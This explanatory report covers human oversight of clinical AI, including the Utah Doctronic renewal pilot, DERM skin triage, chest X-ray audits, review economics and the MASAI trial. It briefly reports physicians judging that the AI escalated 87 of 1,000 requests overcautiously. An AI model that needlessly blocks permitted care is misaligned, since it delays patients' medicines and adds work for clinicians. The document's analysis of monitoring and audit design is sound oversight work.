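Professional bodies can recommend more than the law requires, though they usually cannot enforce it. In January 2024, five radiology societies from the United States, Canada, Europe, and Australia and New Zealand published a joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). It recommends that radiologists test a model's accuracy on their own patients before using it and monitor it afterwards for drift in accuracy. The second recommendation is more specific than Article 26, which requires hospitals to monitor a system's "operation".

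Brady and colleagues say that systems that work autonomously or continue to learn pose greater risks to patients and therefore need more monitoring. They also warn that automation bias may be worse when radiologists are tired or too few to supervise the software properly. Departments short of radiologists have the most to gain from autonomous software, but they may also be the least able to check it.

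The societies also want patients to know when AI is involved in their care. Article 26's duty to inform people applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, so a product is not covered merely because it is a medical device.

### American guidance and the 9% finding

The FDA has also been working on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to Dolin and colleagues, the agency emphasises continuing evaluation in its guidelines on medical software, including prospective and statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. They add that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats monitoring after release as central to its framework for managing AI risk.

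Few manufacturers seem to have planned for surveillance after go-live. Dolin and colleagues cite an earlier review that found surveillance plans for 9% of FDA-registered AI tools. If the reviewers searched only published approval documents, they may have missed plans that manufacturers never made public, and 9% would be too low. However, some plans may never have been carried out, so the share of tools with working surveillance could be lower than 9%. The figure also does not measure how many hospitals monitor these tools themselves.

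## Reducing review in stages: prescription renewals, skin lesions and chest X-rays

European law leaves the rate of human review largely to manufacturers and hospitals. In Utah, a contract between the state and a company sets the rate and lowers it in stages. NHS services face a similar decision about when clinicians can stop reviewing the skin lesions and chest X-rays that software classifies as harmless.

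### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic is an American company whose language-model agents question patients online. Under a temporary waiver of some licensing rules, Utah lets Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The state and the company signed the terms in October 2025, in a document still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*.

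The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and the drug, then checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If Surescripts lists a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether the drug still works. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the case to a physician. It can't start a drug or change a dose. Patients paid $4 per renewal at launch in January 2026, according to Medical Economics (2026).

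### The review schedule

The agreement has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review of the AI's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase three, Doctronic must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review clinical outcomes once a year.

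Two press accounts differ from the signed text. Medical Economics reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The drug list has at least nine classes, so that rule would require at least 2,250 reviews before every class qualified. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in phase two. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, but the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* still described the original schedule in April 2026. An analysis in JAMA Health Forum, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), also gives the first quota as 250 patients.

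Reviewing 250 decisions per class would have been a much better test. If 250 patients each renew one prescription, and the list has about 190 drugs, the average is 1.3 patients per drug. Physicians could finish phase one without seeing any renewals of some of the riskier drugs. Even if they found no errors, the overall error rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often the AI approves a request and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no required level for either. State officials say Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two begins, so the decision depends on their judgment.

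### The first five months

Utah published five months of results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report them as percentages, which work out as follows:

| Per 1,000 requests | AI recommended renewal | AI escalated to a physician |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 720 | 280 |
| First physician agreed with the AI | 655 (91%) | 193 (69%) |
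| First physician disagreed | 65 (9%) | 87 (31%) |

In the 65 disputed renewals, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. In the 87 disputed escalations, the physician thought the AI had been too cautious. The first physician agreed with the AI on about 85% of all requests.

A second physician then reviewed the 65 disputed renewals and sided with the AI in about 43 of them. In the other 22 or so, both physicians wanted more information. This second review produced the more flattering figure of 97%, which *Doc in a Box* (2026), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, correctly describes as the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians accepted.

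A second review of disagreements alone can only raise the agreement rate, because nobody re-examines the renewals that the first physician accepted. Suppose two physicians each query 9% of renewals at random. At least one of them would accept 99.2% of the renewals, but both would accept only 82.8%. The real disagreements don't look random, because the second physician queried about a third of the disputed renewals, compared with the roughly 9% expected by chance. Some of those renewals probably did need another test or question.

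Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget reports the number of cases. If the results covered 250 requests, 180 would have been recommended renewals, and the 95% confidence interval around the 91% would run from about 86% to 94%.

The reviewers almost certainly saw the AI's answer, because the agreement has physicians review each "AI-generated renewal decision", including the quality of its clinical reasoning, and does not mention blinding. They were signing off on the AI's decisions, so automation bias could have raised how often they agreed with it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed anything it failed to ask about, such as a recent fall in a patient taking a blood thinner.

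Blinding would take little extra work here, because the physicians already read every case in phase one and the main question has only two answers, to renew or to ask for more. Doctronic could hide the AI's recommendation until the physician had chosen an answer. Blinding alone wouldn't fill the gaps in the transcript, though.

The state later told its medical board, in slides titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. The published percentages can't establish this, because the second physician saw only the disputed renewals. Measuring agreement between physicians would require two of them to judge the same ordinary cases independently.

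About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its web page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its AI and physicians as more than a minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Physicians were still approving every renewal, so the absence of serious incidents does not show what the AI would do alone.

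Doctronic can also "tune the system" to approve more requests after seeing the overcautious escalations, co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare. This could spare patients some unnecessary appointments. But a version that approves the 87 overcautious cases would probably also approve some of the 193 that physicians thought the AI was right to escalate. Reviews of the cautious version would give little evidence of how often that happens.

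### The dispute over the pilot

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep refilling a drug without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

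State officials refused the next day, replying that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They could also modify or cancel the pilot. Their answer is fair for phase one, but it does much less to address the board's objection to letting AI take over the decision, which is the purpose of the later phases.

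Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded part of the board's case in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). A pharmacy record lists the drugs a patient has received, but it lacks blood pressure readings, test results and diagnoses that the patient may not mention. The office accepted that this missing history matters most in long-term treatment, the kind Doctronic handles. It still recommended against requiring access to patients' full health records, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Instead, Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and note the reason if they declined.

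Two of the office's arguments for the softer rule are weak. The first is that physicians review every renewal in phase one, but that protection ends with phase one, and until then the physicians may be working from the same incomplete record. The second is that the drug list already excludes medicines requiring routine laboratory monitoring, but the same memorandum proposes requiring laboratory results on file for four drugs that were on the list: the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

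The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the state had removed several medications by July, but the state's slides mention only one.

It also wanted changes to Doctronic's terms of service. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. With a cap that low, the company would have had little financial reason to keep paying physicians to look for errors.

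In June the American College of Physicians (2026) joined the dispute, writing to the board that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to use independently. It also warned about automation bias. It wants physicians to keep approving renewals in advance until there is independent, peer-reviewed evidence on missed problems, medication errors, wrongly approved or denied refills and effects on different patient groups.

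The College is right about agreement rates, whether the figure is 91% or 97%, because an AI and a physician can agree and both be wrong. It also argues that the renewals physicians queried show the need for their continued involvement. This is less convincing, because a second physician considered about two-thirds of those queries unnecessary, and some of them would only have delayed a patient's medicine.

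Neither side has good evidence on how safely doctors renew prescriptions now. The board describes a careful reassessment at every refill. The office describes covering clinicians working through a queue of requests with little individual review, and admits that precise national data are limited. Independent reviewers could judge a mixed set of renewals by Doctronic and ordinary clinics without knowing the source of each one. If clinics often renew drugs without recent test results, the AI could have real faults and still be no worse than the clinics.

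### The pilot in late 2026

Physicians still had to approve every renewal in October 2026, nine months after launch, according to the Hungarian news article *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026). The agreement runs for 12 months from signature and can be extended once, by up to 12 months. The first term was therefore due to end in late October, and the pilot was very unlikely to reach phase three without an extension.

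The state has begun an independent evaluation, but neither its slides nor Fierce Healthcare reports any results from it. Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in 2026. As of July, the only publication about its technology was a paper by its own scientists that nobody had independently reviewed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The paper is presumably the study cited in the agreement, in which the AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. Treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a drug someone has taken for years is still safe, so even if that result is sound, it wouldn't validate the renewals.

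Utah has expanded the programme anyway. On 5 October it announced three more healthcare pilots and agreements with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators will help oversee the effort.

August AI, one of the new companies, will also renew prescriptions, with review before issue at first and after issue in later phases, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Another, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its AI can give adults new prescriptions for certain acne treatments. Physicians check these prescriptions before issue at first, and some checks may later move to after issue, Origo reports. An acne cream carries less risk than a blood thinner, but a new prescription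 lacks the physician's earlier decision that a renewal relies on.

### Legion Health's pass marks

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set stricter terms for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. Physicians review the first 250 requests before the pharmacy receives the prescription, and the AI's decisions must match theirs in more than 98% of cases. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the required agreement rises to more than 99%. After that, review drops to a monthly random sample. The AI can't renew antipsychotics or controlled drugs such as benzodiazepines, and it must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

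These pass marks allow at most 4 disagreements in the first 250 requests and 9 in the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both have failed the first test. Legion's narrower range of drugs may make agreement easier to reach, but a fixed threshold makes it harder for the state to approve a disappointing result.

With a sample of 250, Legion could still pass or fail the first stage by luck. If physicians would dispute 3% of its decisions in the long run, it would have about a 13% chance of passing. If they would dispute only 1%, it would still have about an 11% chance of failing.

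How the company counts agreement matters even more. With the two imaginary physicians who each query 9% of renewals, the company would fail the first test if only the first physician's answers counted, but would pass both tests if a renewal counted as agreed when either physician accepted it. The state's summary doesn't specify which count applies. A pass mark also gives the company a reason to choose agreeable reviewers, since a physician who approves everything without reading it produces 100% agreement. Blinding the reviewers, or planting a few unsafe requests among the real ones, would make it much harder to meet the threshold with inattentive reviewers.

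### DERM and skin lesions

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of skin lesions from patients GPs have urgently referred for suspected cancer. Staff take the photographs through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier. Patients whose lesions DERM classifies as harmless can leave the urgent pathway, and the others go on to a dermatologist.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS, supports using DERM while services gather more evidence. Initially, a clinician provides a second read. A service can move to autonomous use once it is confident in the software's local performance. The second read continues for patients with black or brown skin, because there is much less evidence of DERM's accuracy for them.

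That exception makes sense because average accuracy can be high even when the tool performs poorly in a small group. Suppose a service assesses 5,000 patients a year, 200 of whom have black or brown skin, and two of those 200 have skin cancer. Even if DERM detects both, its true sensitivity in that group could still be well below 50%. The service would need decades to gather enough cancers by itself, so only results pooled across many services could justify ending the second read for these patients. Until then, their protection depends on how well the second reader recognises cancer on darker skin.

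Much of the evidence on DERM's accuracy in NHS use comes from surveillance by Skin Analytics, the company that sells it, and the results are favourable. The company has an interest in good figures, but it is also legally expected to collect the data. The greater difficulty is finding the cancers that DERM misses. If DERM flags a lesion and a surgeon removes it, a pathologist can establish what it was, but lesions that DERM classifies as harmless are not normally removed.

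If DERM wrongly recommends discharging a patient with skin cancer, a clinician may spot the mistake during the second-read stage and keep the patient on the urgent pathway. In autonomous use, the cancer is found only if the patient returns with a growing lesion, or if someone matches the list of discharged patients against later pathology or cancer records. The patient may also go to a different hospital, which would have no reason to tell the first hospital or the company. Suppose DERM discharges 1,000 lesions, five of them cancers, and only two of the patients with cancer return within a year. A surveillance report counting only those two would give a negative predictive value (NPV) of 99.8%, when the true value is 99.5%.

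A service could therefore look more accurate after it stops the second read, because it no longer finds some of its mistakes. Before the change, it should arrange to match discharged patients' records with later cancer diagnoses and to keep second reads for a random share of cases. The matching would find cancers that the second readers also missed, and the random second reads would find visible errors sooner.

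### Chest X-rays called normal

As long as radiologists report every chest X-ray, a hospital can check its software at little extra cost, because each film has both an AI result and a radiologist's report. Staff can look up the films on which the two differ. Researchers in the NHS silent trial found the 31 clinically significant misses this way.

Radiologists also find old errors during ordinary work. A radiologist reading a CT scan that shows lung cancer may look back at last year's X-ray and notice that the tumour was already visible. The department can then discuss the case and count it as a discrepancy.

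These discrepancy audits end when radiologists stop reporting the films, because there is no report to compare with the software's result. If the hospitals in the silent trial let the software clear films alone, the 12,422 it classifies as normal each year would no longer produce any routine discrepancies, even if it began to miss twice as much disease. Checking old films after a later scan could still reveal misses, but only in patients who return for one, and it may come too late to help them.

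*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes re-reading a random sample of the cleared films instead. Re-reading a tenth of them would mean about 1,240 films a year in the silent trial's hospitals. Like the 5% audit described earlier, this would protect few patients directly and give only a rough warning of a change, but it is far better than recording zero errors because nobody has looked for them.

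A radiologist who knows that a film comes from the audit also knows that the software called it normal. To blind the re-reads, the hospital can mix the cleared films into the ordinary worklist with those the software has flagged, so that every film gets a routine report. In the silent trial's hospitals, the 1,240 films would make up only about 2% of that list.

This would introduce some bias, because a radiologist who knows that the software flagged almost every film on the list may search harder than usual and report more doubtful shadows. A hospital mainly concerned with missed disease could accept this bias, but it should still send each reported finding to an adjudicator before counting it as an AI error, because some of the shadows will be harmless.

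### Reducing and restoring review

| Arrangement | What allows less review | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Patient quotas and the state's judgment of safety | A decision by the state |
| Legion Health | Agreement above 98%, then above 99% | No automatic rule in the state's summary |
| DERM | Local confidence in its accuracy | Loss of that confidence |
| ChestLink | CE mark and a test on the hospital's own past films | A hospital's decision, informed by re-reading if it does any |
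| Vara's mammogram triage | CE mark | Monitoring signals outside set limits |

Most of these arrangements specify how to reduce review in more detail than how to restore it. Utah's agreement lets the office impose further safeguards, end the pilot, or demand a plan if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations. But it has no rule that returns the system from sampling to full review after a certain number of errors. Vara's automatic return to full reading is better in this respect, although its value depends on whether the signals that trigger it respond to missed cancers, which a drift alarm could fail to detect.

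Small samples alone are a poor trigger for restoring full review. Suppose Doctronic's AI reaches phase three and issues 1,000 renewals a month, of which physicians review 50. Assume that physicians reviewing thoroughly would object to 3% of renewals, roughly the share that two physicians queried in the first five months, and that an update doubles this to 6%. If the state restores full review whenever physicians object to five or more renewals in a month's sample, it has about an 18% chance of catching the change each month and would take between five and six months on average. By then, Doctronic would have issued about 170 more objectionable renewals than it would have without the update.

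Restoring full review after every significant update would work much better. At that volume, physicians would review 250 renewals in about a week. They would object to an average of 15 after the harmful update, compared with seven or eight before it. An alarm set at 13 or more objections would detect the change almost three times in four, with about a 4% chance of a false alarm. Physicians could also stop the doubtful renewals before they reached a pharmacy.

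TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Utah's slides now list her among the advisers. Adding a new class of drugs should restart review for that class, and installing a new X-ray machine should restart it for films from that machine. Random sampling is still necessary to catch unannounced changes, such as a shift in the kinds of patients who use the service.

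When an alarm sounds, someone has to review the cases that the system cleared since the last reassuring audit, as well as future cases. At the NHS trial's volume, five months of cleared chest X-rays would come to about 5,200 films. For Doctronic, physicians would have to find patients who might still be taking a drug that the AI should not have renewed.

All of this needs clinicians with time to spare, and a shortage of them is a main reason for using the software. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health said at the Utah announcement that up to 40% of today's providers will have retired by 2035, KPCW reports. If a service relies on autonomous AI to replace them, it may have nobody to take over when the AI fails. Before reducing review, the service should therefore establish who would resume full review and how quickly they could start.

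## What review costs and when it cancels the gain from automation

If clinicians check every output, the hospital pays for the software and for much of the work the software was supposed to replace. Some of the costs are easy to overlook because they don't appear on an invoice.

### The costs of review

| Cost | When it arises |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | For every case that someone checks |
| Adjudication | When reviewer and software disagree, and for a sample of agreements |
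| Monitoring staff and software | All year, however few cases the system handles |
| Delay | When a patient's result has to wait for a reviewer |
| False alarms | When staff investigate a change that turns out to be harmless |
| Wrongful overrides | When a reviewer rejects a correct output and the patient has an unnecessary test or appointment |

Monitoring staff are hard to find, and audits can be slow. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told KFF Health News that auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. The workload is modest, averaging 57.5 hours per model, about the time a dermatologist would need to review 345 cases at ten minutes each. The eight to ten months are a bigger problem, because an algorithm like the one at the University of Pennsylvania could fail hundreds of patients before the audit was finished.

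Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he did not believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in use in its own clinics. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association said there was no standard for evaluating or monitoring such tools, which leaves each hospital to design its own audit. Some experts suggested having AI monitor AI, with a human specialist watching both, but everyone interviewed accepted that this would cost even more. Shah asked, hypothetically, whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%.

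### What DERM's second read costs

NICE lists the price of the skin cancer software DERM as £30 per referral. A hospital pays £8.20 more if its own staff review cases on the company's platform, and £17 more for a second read by one of the company's dermatologists.

The £17 applies only to the cases that DERM calls benign, because the others go to an NHS dermatologist anyway. *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral on the urgent suspected cancer pathway* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this pathway and estimates that DERM would clear about 52% of the lesions it assesses, so the second read would add about £9 per assessed lesion. The figure per referral is lower because DERM can't assess every lesion. *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, by Skin Analytics, the company that makes DERM, estimates that dropping the second read saves about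 £60,000 per 10,000 referrals, or £6 each.

Hospitals get a discount of £2.30 per referral if they share more than half of their biopsy results with DERM's manufacturer. This is a cheap way to collect a reference standard for the lesions DERM flags, but not for those it clears.

The second read also has a much larger indirect cost, as Skin Analytics' own economic model illustrates. Walton and colleagues report these results from it:

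| Pathway | Patients discharged before a face-to-face appointment | Average cost per referral |
|---|---|---|
| DERM alone | 36.9% | £118 |
| Dermatologist reviews photographs (teledermatology) | 30.9% | £146 |
| DERM with second read | 15.7% | £172 |

DERM alone saves £28 per referral compared with teledermatology, and adding the second read turns that saving into a loss of £26. The reading fee accounts for only about £6 of the £54 difference. Second readers also send another 21 patients in every 100 to a face-to-face appointment, at £142 each, which adds about £30. The published inputs do not account for the remaining £18 or so.

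The cost comparison with teledermatology depends heavily on the share of harmless lesions that dermatologists correctly clear when reviewing photographs. The company's model assumes 35%, an average from NHS pilot sites and other real-world data, but a published review put the figure at 84.3%. With the higher figure, both DERM pathways cost more than teledermatology, so there is no saving for the second read to cancel.

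Over a patient's lifetime, the extra cost of adding a second read to DERM narrows to about £21, partly because second readers prevent some missed diagnoses. The average patient gains about 0.0008 of a quality-adjusted life-year (QALY). One QALY is a year in full health, so this gain is equivalent to about seven hours. The second read therefore costs £24,655 per QALY gained, within the £20,000 to £30,000 range that NICE has traditionally treated as the limit of good value.

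A short delay could cancel a gain this small. The company's model deducts about half of a patient's quality of life (0.505) for as long as the patient waits for a result. At that rate, an average delay of 15 hours per patient would remove as much health as the second read adds, unless the model already accounts for the delay. Half is a very large deduction for anxiety, but a delay is possible, as Walton and colleagues mention longer waits in a Leicester pilot that used DERM with a second read.

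### The NHS evaluation

The Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an evaluation of DERM covering 9,649 patients at four NHS sites. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)* gives the estimated return on each pound spent, compared with seeing every patient face to face:

| Setting | With second read | Without second read |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital services | £1.70 | £2.00 |
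| Community hub | £1.10 | £1.00 |

The community hub had only 537 patients, so its 10p difference means little.

The hospital figures seem to favour dropping the second read, although its lower return per pound is not enough to show this. A larger programme can return less per pound and still produce a larger total benefit. Suppose DERM alone costs £100 and returns £200, for a net gain of £100. If the second read raised the cost to £150 and the return to £255, the return per pound would fall from £2 to £1.70, but the net gain would rise to £105. With these two ratios, the second read leaves the NHS better off only if it adds more than about 43% to the cost. At £17 for the cleared cases alone, it probably adds much less.

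The evaluators estimated that dropping the second read would slightly lower costs and slightly improve patients' health at every site, while in the company's model it made health slightly worse. The evaluators called their analysis broadly inconclusive because of inconsistent data. A separate review of the Leicester pilot by the consultancy Edge Health found a return of £1.05 per pound. Skin Analytics said the cost of the second read had reduced that return.

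Second readers in the NHS evaluation overturned 754 (36%) of DERM's potential discharges, which implies they read about 2,094 cases. They found seven cancers, most of them low-risk basal cell carcinomas, the most common and least dangerous type of skin cancer. Hospital dermatologists later discharged 307 of the 754 patients.

At £17 each, 2,094 second reads cost about £35,600. If each of the 307 discharged patients had a face-to-face appointment at £142, those appointments added another £43,600, bringing the cost to about £11,300 per cancer found. Counting appointments for all 747 overturned cases without cancer would raise the cost per cancer found to about £20,200, although some of those patients may have needed treatment for a precancerous lesion. The cost would be lower if the dermatologists could settle most cases from the photographs.

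Whether £11,300 is good value depends on the cancer. It would be good value for a melanoma that would otherwise have spread. A basal cell carcinoma rarely spreads, but it can destroy surrounding tissue if untreated. The company's model assumes that an undiagnosed basal cell carcinoma never gets worse, while treating one costs money and may leave a scar. The model therefore counts finding one as a loss, which Walton and colleagues doubt is clinically plausible. This lowers the estimated value of the second read, because most of the cancers that second readers found in the NHS evaluation were basal cell carcinomas.

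NIHR ARC KSS also warns that a national rollout with a second read would need dermatologists during a national shortage. NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2025) estimates about 720,000 urgent skin cancer referrals in England in 2024–25, a quarter of them with lesions unsuitable for DERM. If DERM assessed the rest and cleared 52%, second readers would receive about 280,000 cases a year. At ten minutes each, these would take 47,000 hours, or the full-time work of roughly 30 dermatologists. Finding those dermatologists might be harder than finding the money for the fees, which would come to about £4.8 million.

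### The value of reviewing one case

The expected value of having someone review one AI output is

e·s·H − (1 − e)·f·K − R

where:

- e is the share of AI outputs that are wrong
- s is the chance that the reviewer catches an error
- H is the harm averted by catching it, in pounds
- f is the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct output
- K is the cost of doing so
- R is the cost of the review.

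The first term is the average benefit from corrected errors, and the second is the average cost of wrongful overrides. Suppose e is 0.2%, s is 60%, H is £20,000, f is 1%, K is £150 and R is £17. These values are invented for illustration, except the £17, which matches DERM's second read. At the lower end of NICE's traditional range, an H of £20,000 equates the harm from an average error with the loss of about one year of healthy life.

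The benefit of review is 0.002 × 0.6 × £20,000 = £24.00 per case. Wrongful overrides cost 0.998 × 0.01 × £150 = £1.50 and the review itself costs £17, which leaves a net gain of about £5.50. If the error rate is 0.1% instead of 0.2%, the benefit halves to £12 and review loses about £6.50 per case. Review breaks even at an error rate of about 0.154%, or one error in 650 cases.

Halving or doubling one value at a time shows which ones matter most:

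| Value changed | Result if halved | Result if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, e | −£6.50 | +£29.51 |
| Harm averted, H | −£6.50 | +£29.50 |
| Chance of catching an error, s | −£6.50 | Impossible; +£21.50 at 100% |
| Cost of review, R | +£14.00 | −£11.50 |
| Chance of a wrongful override, f | +£6.25 | +£4.01 |
| Cost of a wrongful override, K | +£6.25 | +£4.01 |

Halving the error rate, the harm or the reviewer's skill has the same effect because the formula multiplies them together. Wrongful overrides have little effect at 1%, but they can be far more common. With the other values unchanged, review loses money once clinicians overturn more than about 4.7% of correct outputs. In the DERM evaluation, the 307 patients whom hospital dermatologists later discharged were about 15% of all the cases second readers saw. At that rate, the example gives a loss of about £15.50.

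A hospital usually knows R and can estimate K from its price lists. It can't get e or s from sign-off records, and pricing H requires a judgment about how much to spend to prevent harm. The evidence on e for DERM varies widely. Second readers found cancer in 0.33% of the cases they saw, while Walton and colleagues' figures imply that about 1.5% of cleared lesions are malignant. The patients and methods differ, so the gap doesn't show how many cancers the second readers missed. But if all else were equal, review would be worth more than four times as much at the higher error rate as at the lower one.

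Improving the software makes reviewing each output less worthwhile, because reviewers find fewer errors for the same effort. In this example, a hospital with an error rate of 0.1% would be right to stop reviewing every case. If drift later raised the rate to 0.4%, the hospital would forgo about £29.50 of value for each case it didn't review, and it might not notice. The formula includes only a review's benefit to the patient, not what the hospital learns about the system.

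### What a sampled audit costs

The size of an audit depends mainly on the precision wanted, so its cost per case falls as the service grows. Putting an upper bound of 0.2% on the error rate takes 1,500 reviews that find no errors, which cost £25,500 at £17 each. That is £2.55 a case over 10,000 cases and £0.26 a case over 100,000. A second read of every case would cost £17 a case at any volume.

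A full blinded reading costs more than £17. DERM's second readers receive only the cases it called benign, so blinding them would mean mixing in flagged cases. This adds little cost if a clinician has to read the flagged cases anyway, but reading 1,500 more cases included only as decoys would double the cost of reading. Adjudication adds more readings.

Estimates of what a dermatologist's remote reading costs vary widely. The company's model uses £25, for ten minutes of a consultant's time and 15 minutes of administration. Walton and colleagues point out that the NHS's own reference cost for a first remote appointment with a consultant is about £115. Suppose the audit needs 1,500 blinded readings, and an adjudicator then reads 75 disagreements and 150 randomly chosen agreements, making 1,725 readings in all:

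| | 1,500 second reads at £17 | 1,725 readings at £25 | 1,725 readings at £115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | £25,500 | £43,125 | £198,375 |
| Per case, 10,000 cases | £2.55 | £4.31 | £19.84 |
| Per case, 100,000 cases | £0.26 | £0.43 | £1.98 |

The coordinator's time and any decoys are extra. At £115 a reading, a service with 10,000 cases would pay more for the audit than for a second read of every case at £17, though the second read would not measure the error rate as well. At 100,000 cases, the audit costs less than £2 a case even at £115 a reading. Small services therefore have a strong financial reason to share an audit.

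NICE requires Skin Analytics to monitor DERM's performance regularly, and hospitals only have to do any of this monitoring if they agree to. The company can spread the cost over all its customers, and it says it has 25 NHS partners.

### More reading for riskier cases: the MASAI trial

A hospital can also concentrate its reviewers' time on cases where errors are more likely and more harmful. For example, NICE's rule is that a clinician should review cases from people with black or brown skin. Skin Analytics says this typically involves 2–4% of patients, so in a service with 10,000 referrals it would cost roughly £3,400 to £6,800 in second-read fees.

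MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, tested risk-based reading on a much larger scale. Two breast radiologists usually read each examination, and Lund University notes that such radiologists are in short supply. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

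*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the reading workload fell by 44%. If that figure counts readings, about 12% of examinations in the AI group were read twice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

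| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the confidence interval ends just below that limit, at an 18% increase. The trial therefore supports the claim that saving radiologists' time this way does not cause many more interval cancers, though it does not establish that it causes fewer.

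The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the rest may be cancers that the next screening round would have found, and finding them earlier can be beneficial. Others might never have caused harm, so treating them would be unnecessary. The expert panel considers overdiagnosis unlikely because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, but small cancers can also be overdiagnosed.

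The saving does not seem to have led to many more follow-up tests. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of those in the other group, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, with the software's marks available, so the results don't support leaving mammograms unread by a radiologist. The results also apply to only one version of the software, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a commercial model. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings. With either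 version, MASAI's rule would have assigned more than half of the examinations that preceded these later cancers to a single radiologist.

### What published cost studies leave out

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* measures cost by the number of times the language model has to run. The most important thing this measure leaves out is the time clinicians spend on the cases the software refers to them. To keep accuracy among automatically accepted diagnoses at 98%, the paper's single-run method needs 1.71 runs for each correct diagnosis accepted, while a method that runs the agent five times per case needs 8.30. The researchers report that this reduces computing by about 80%.

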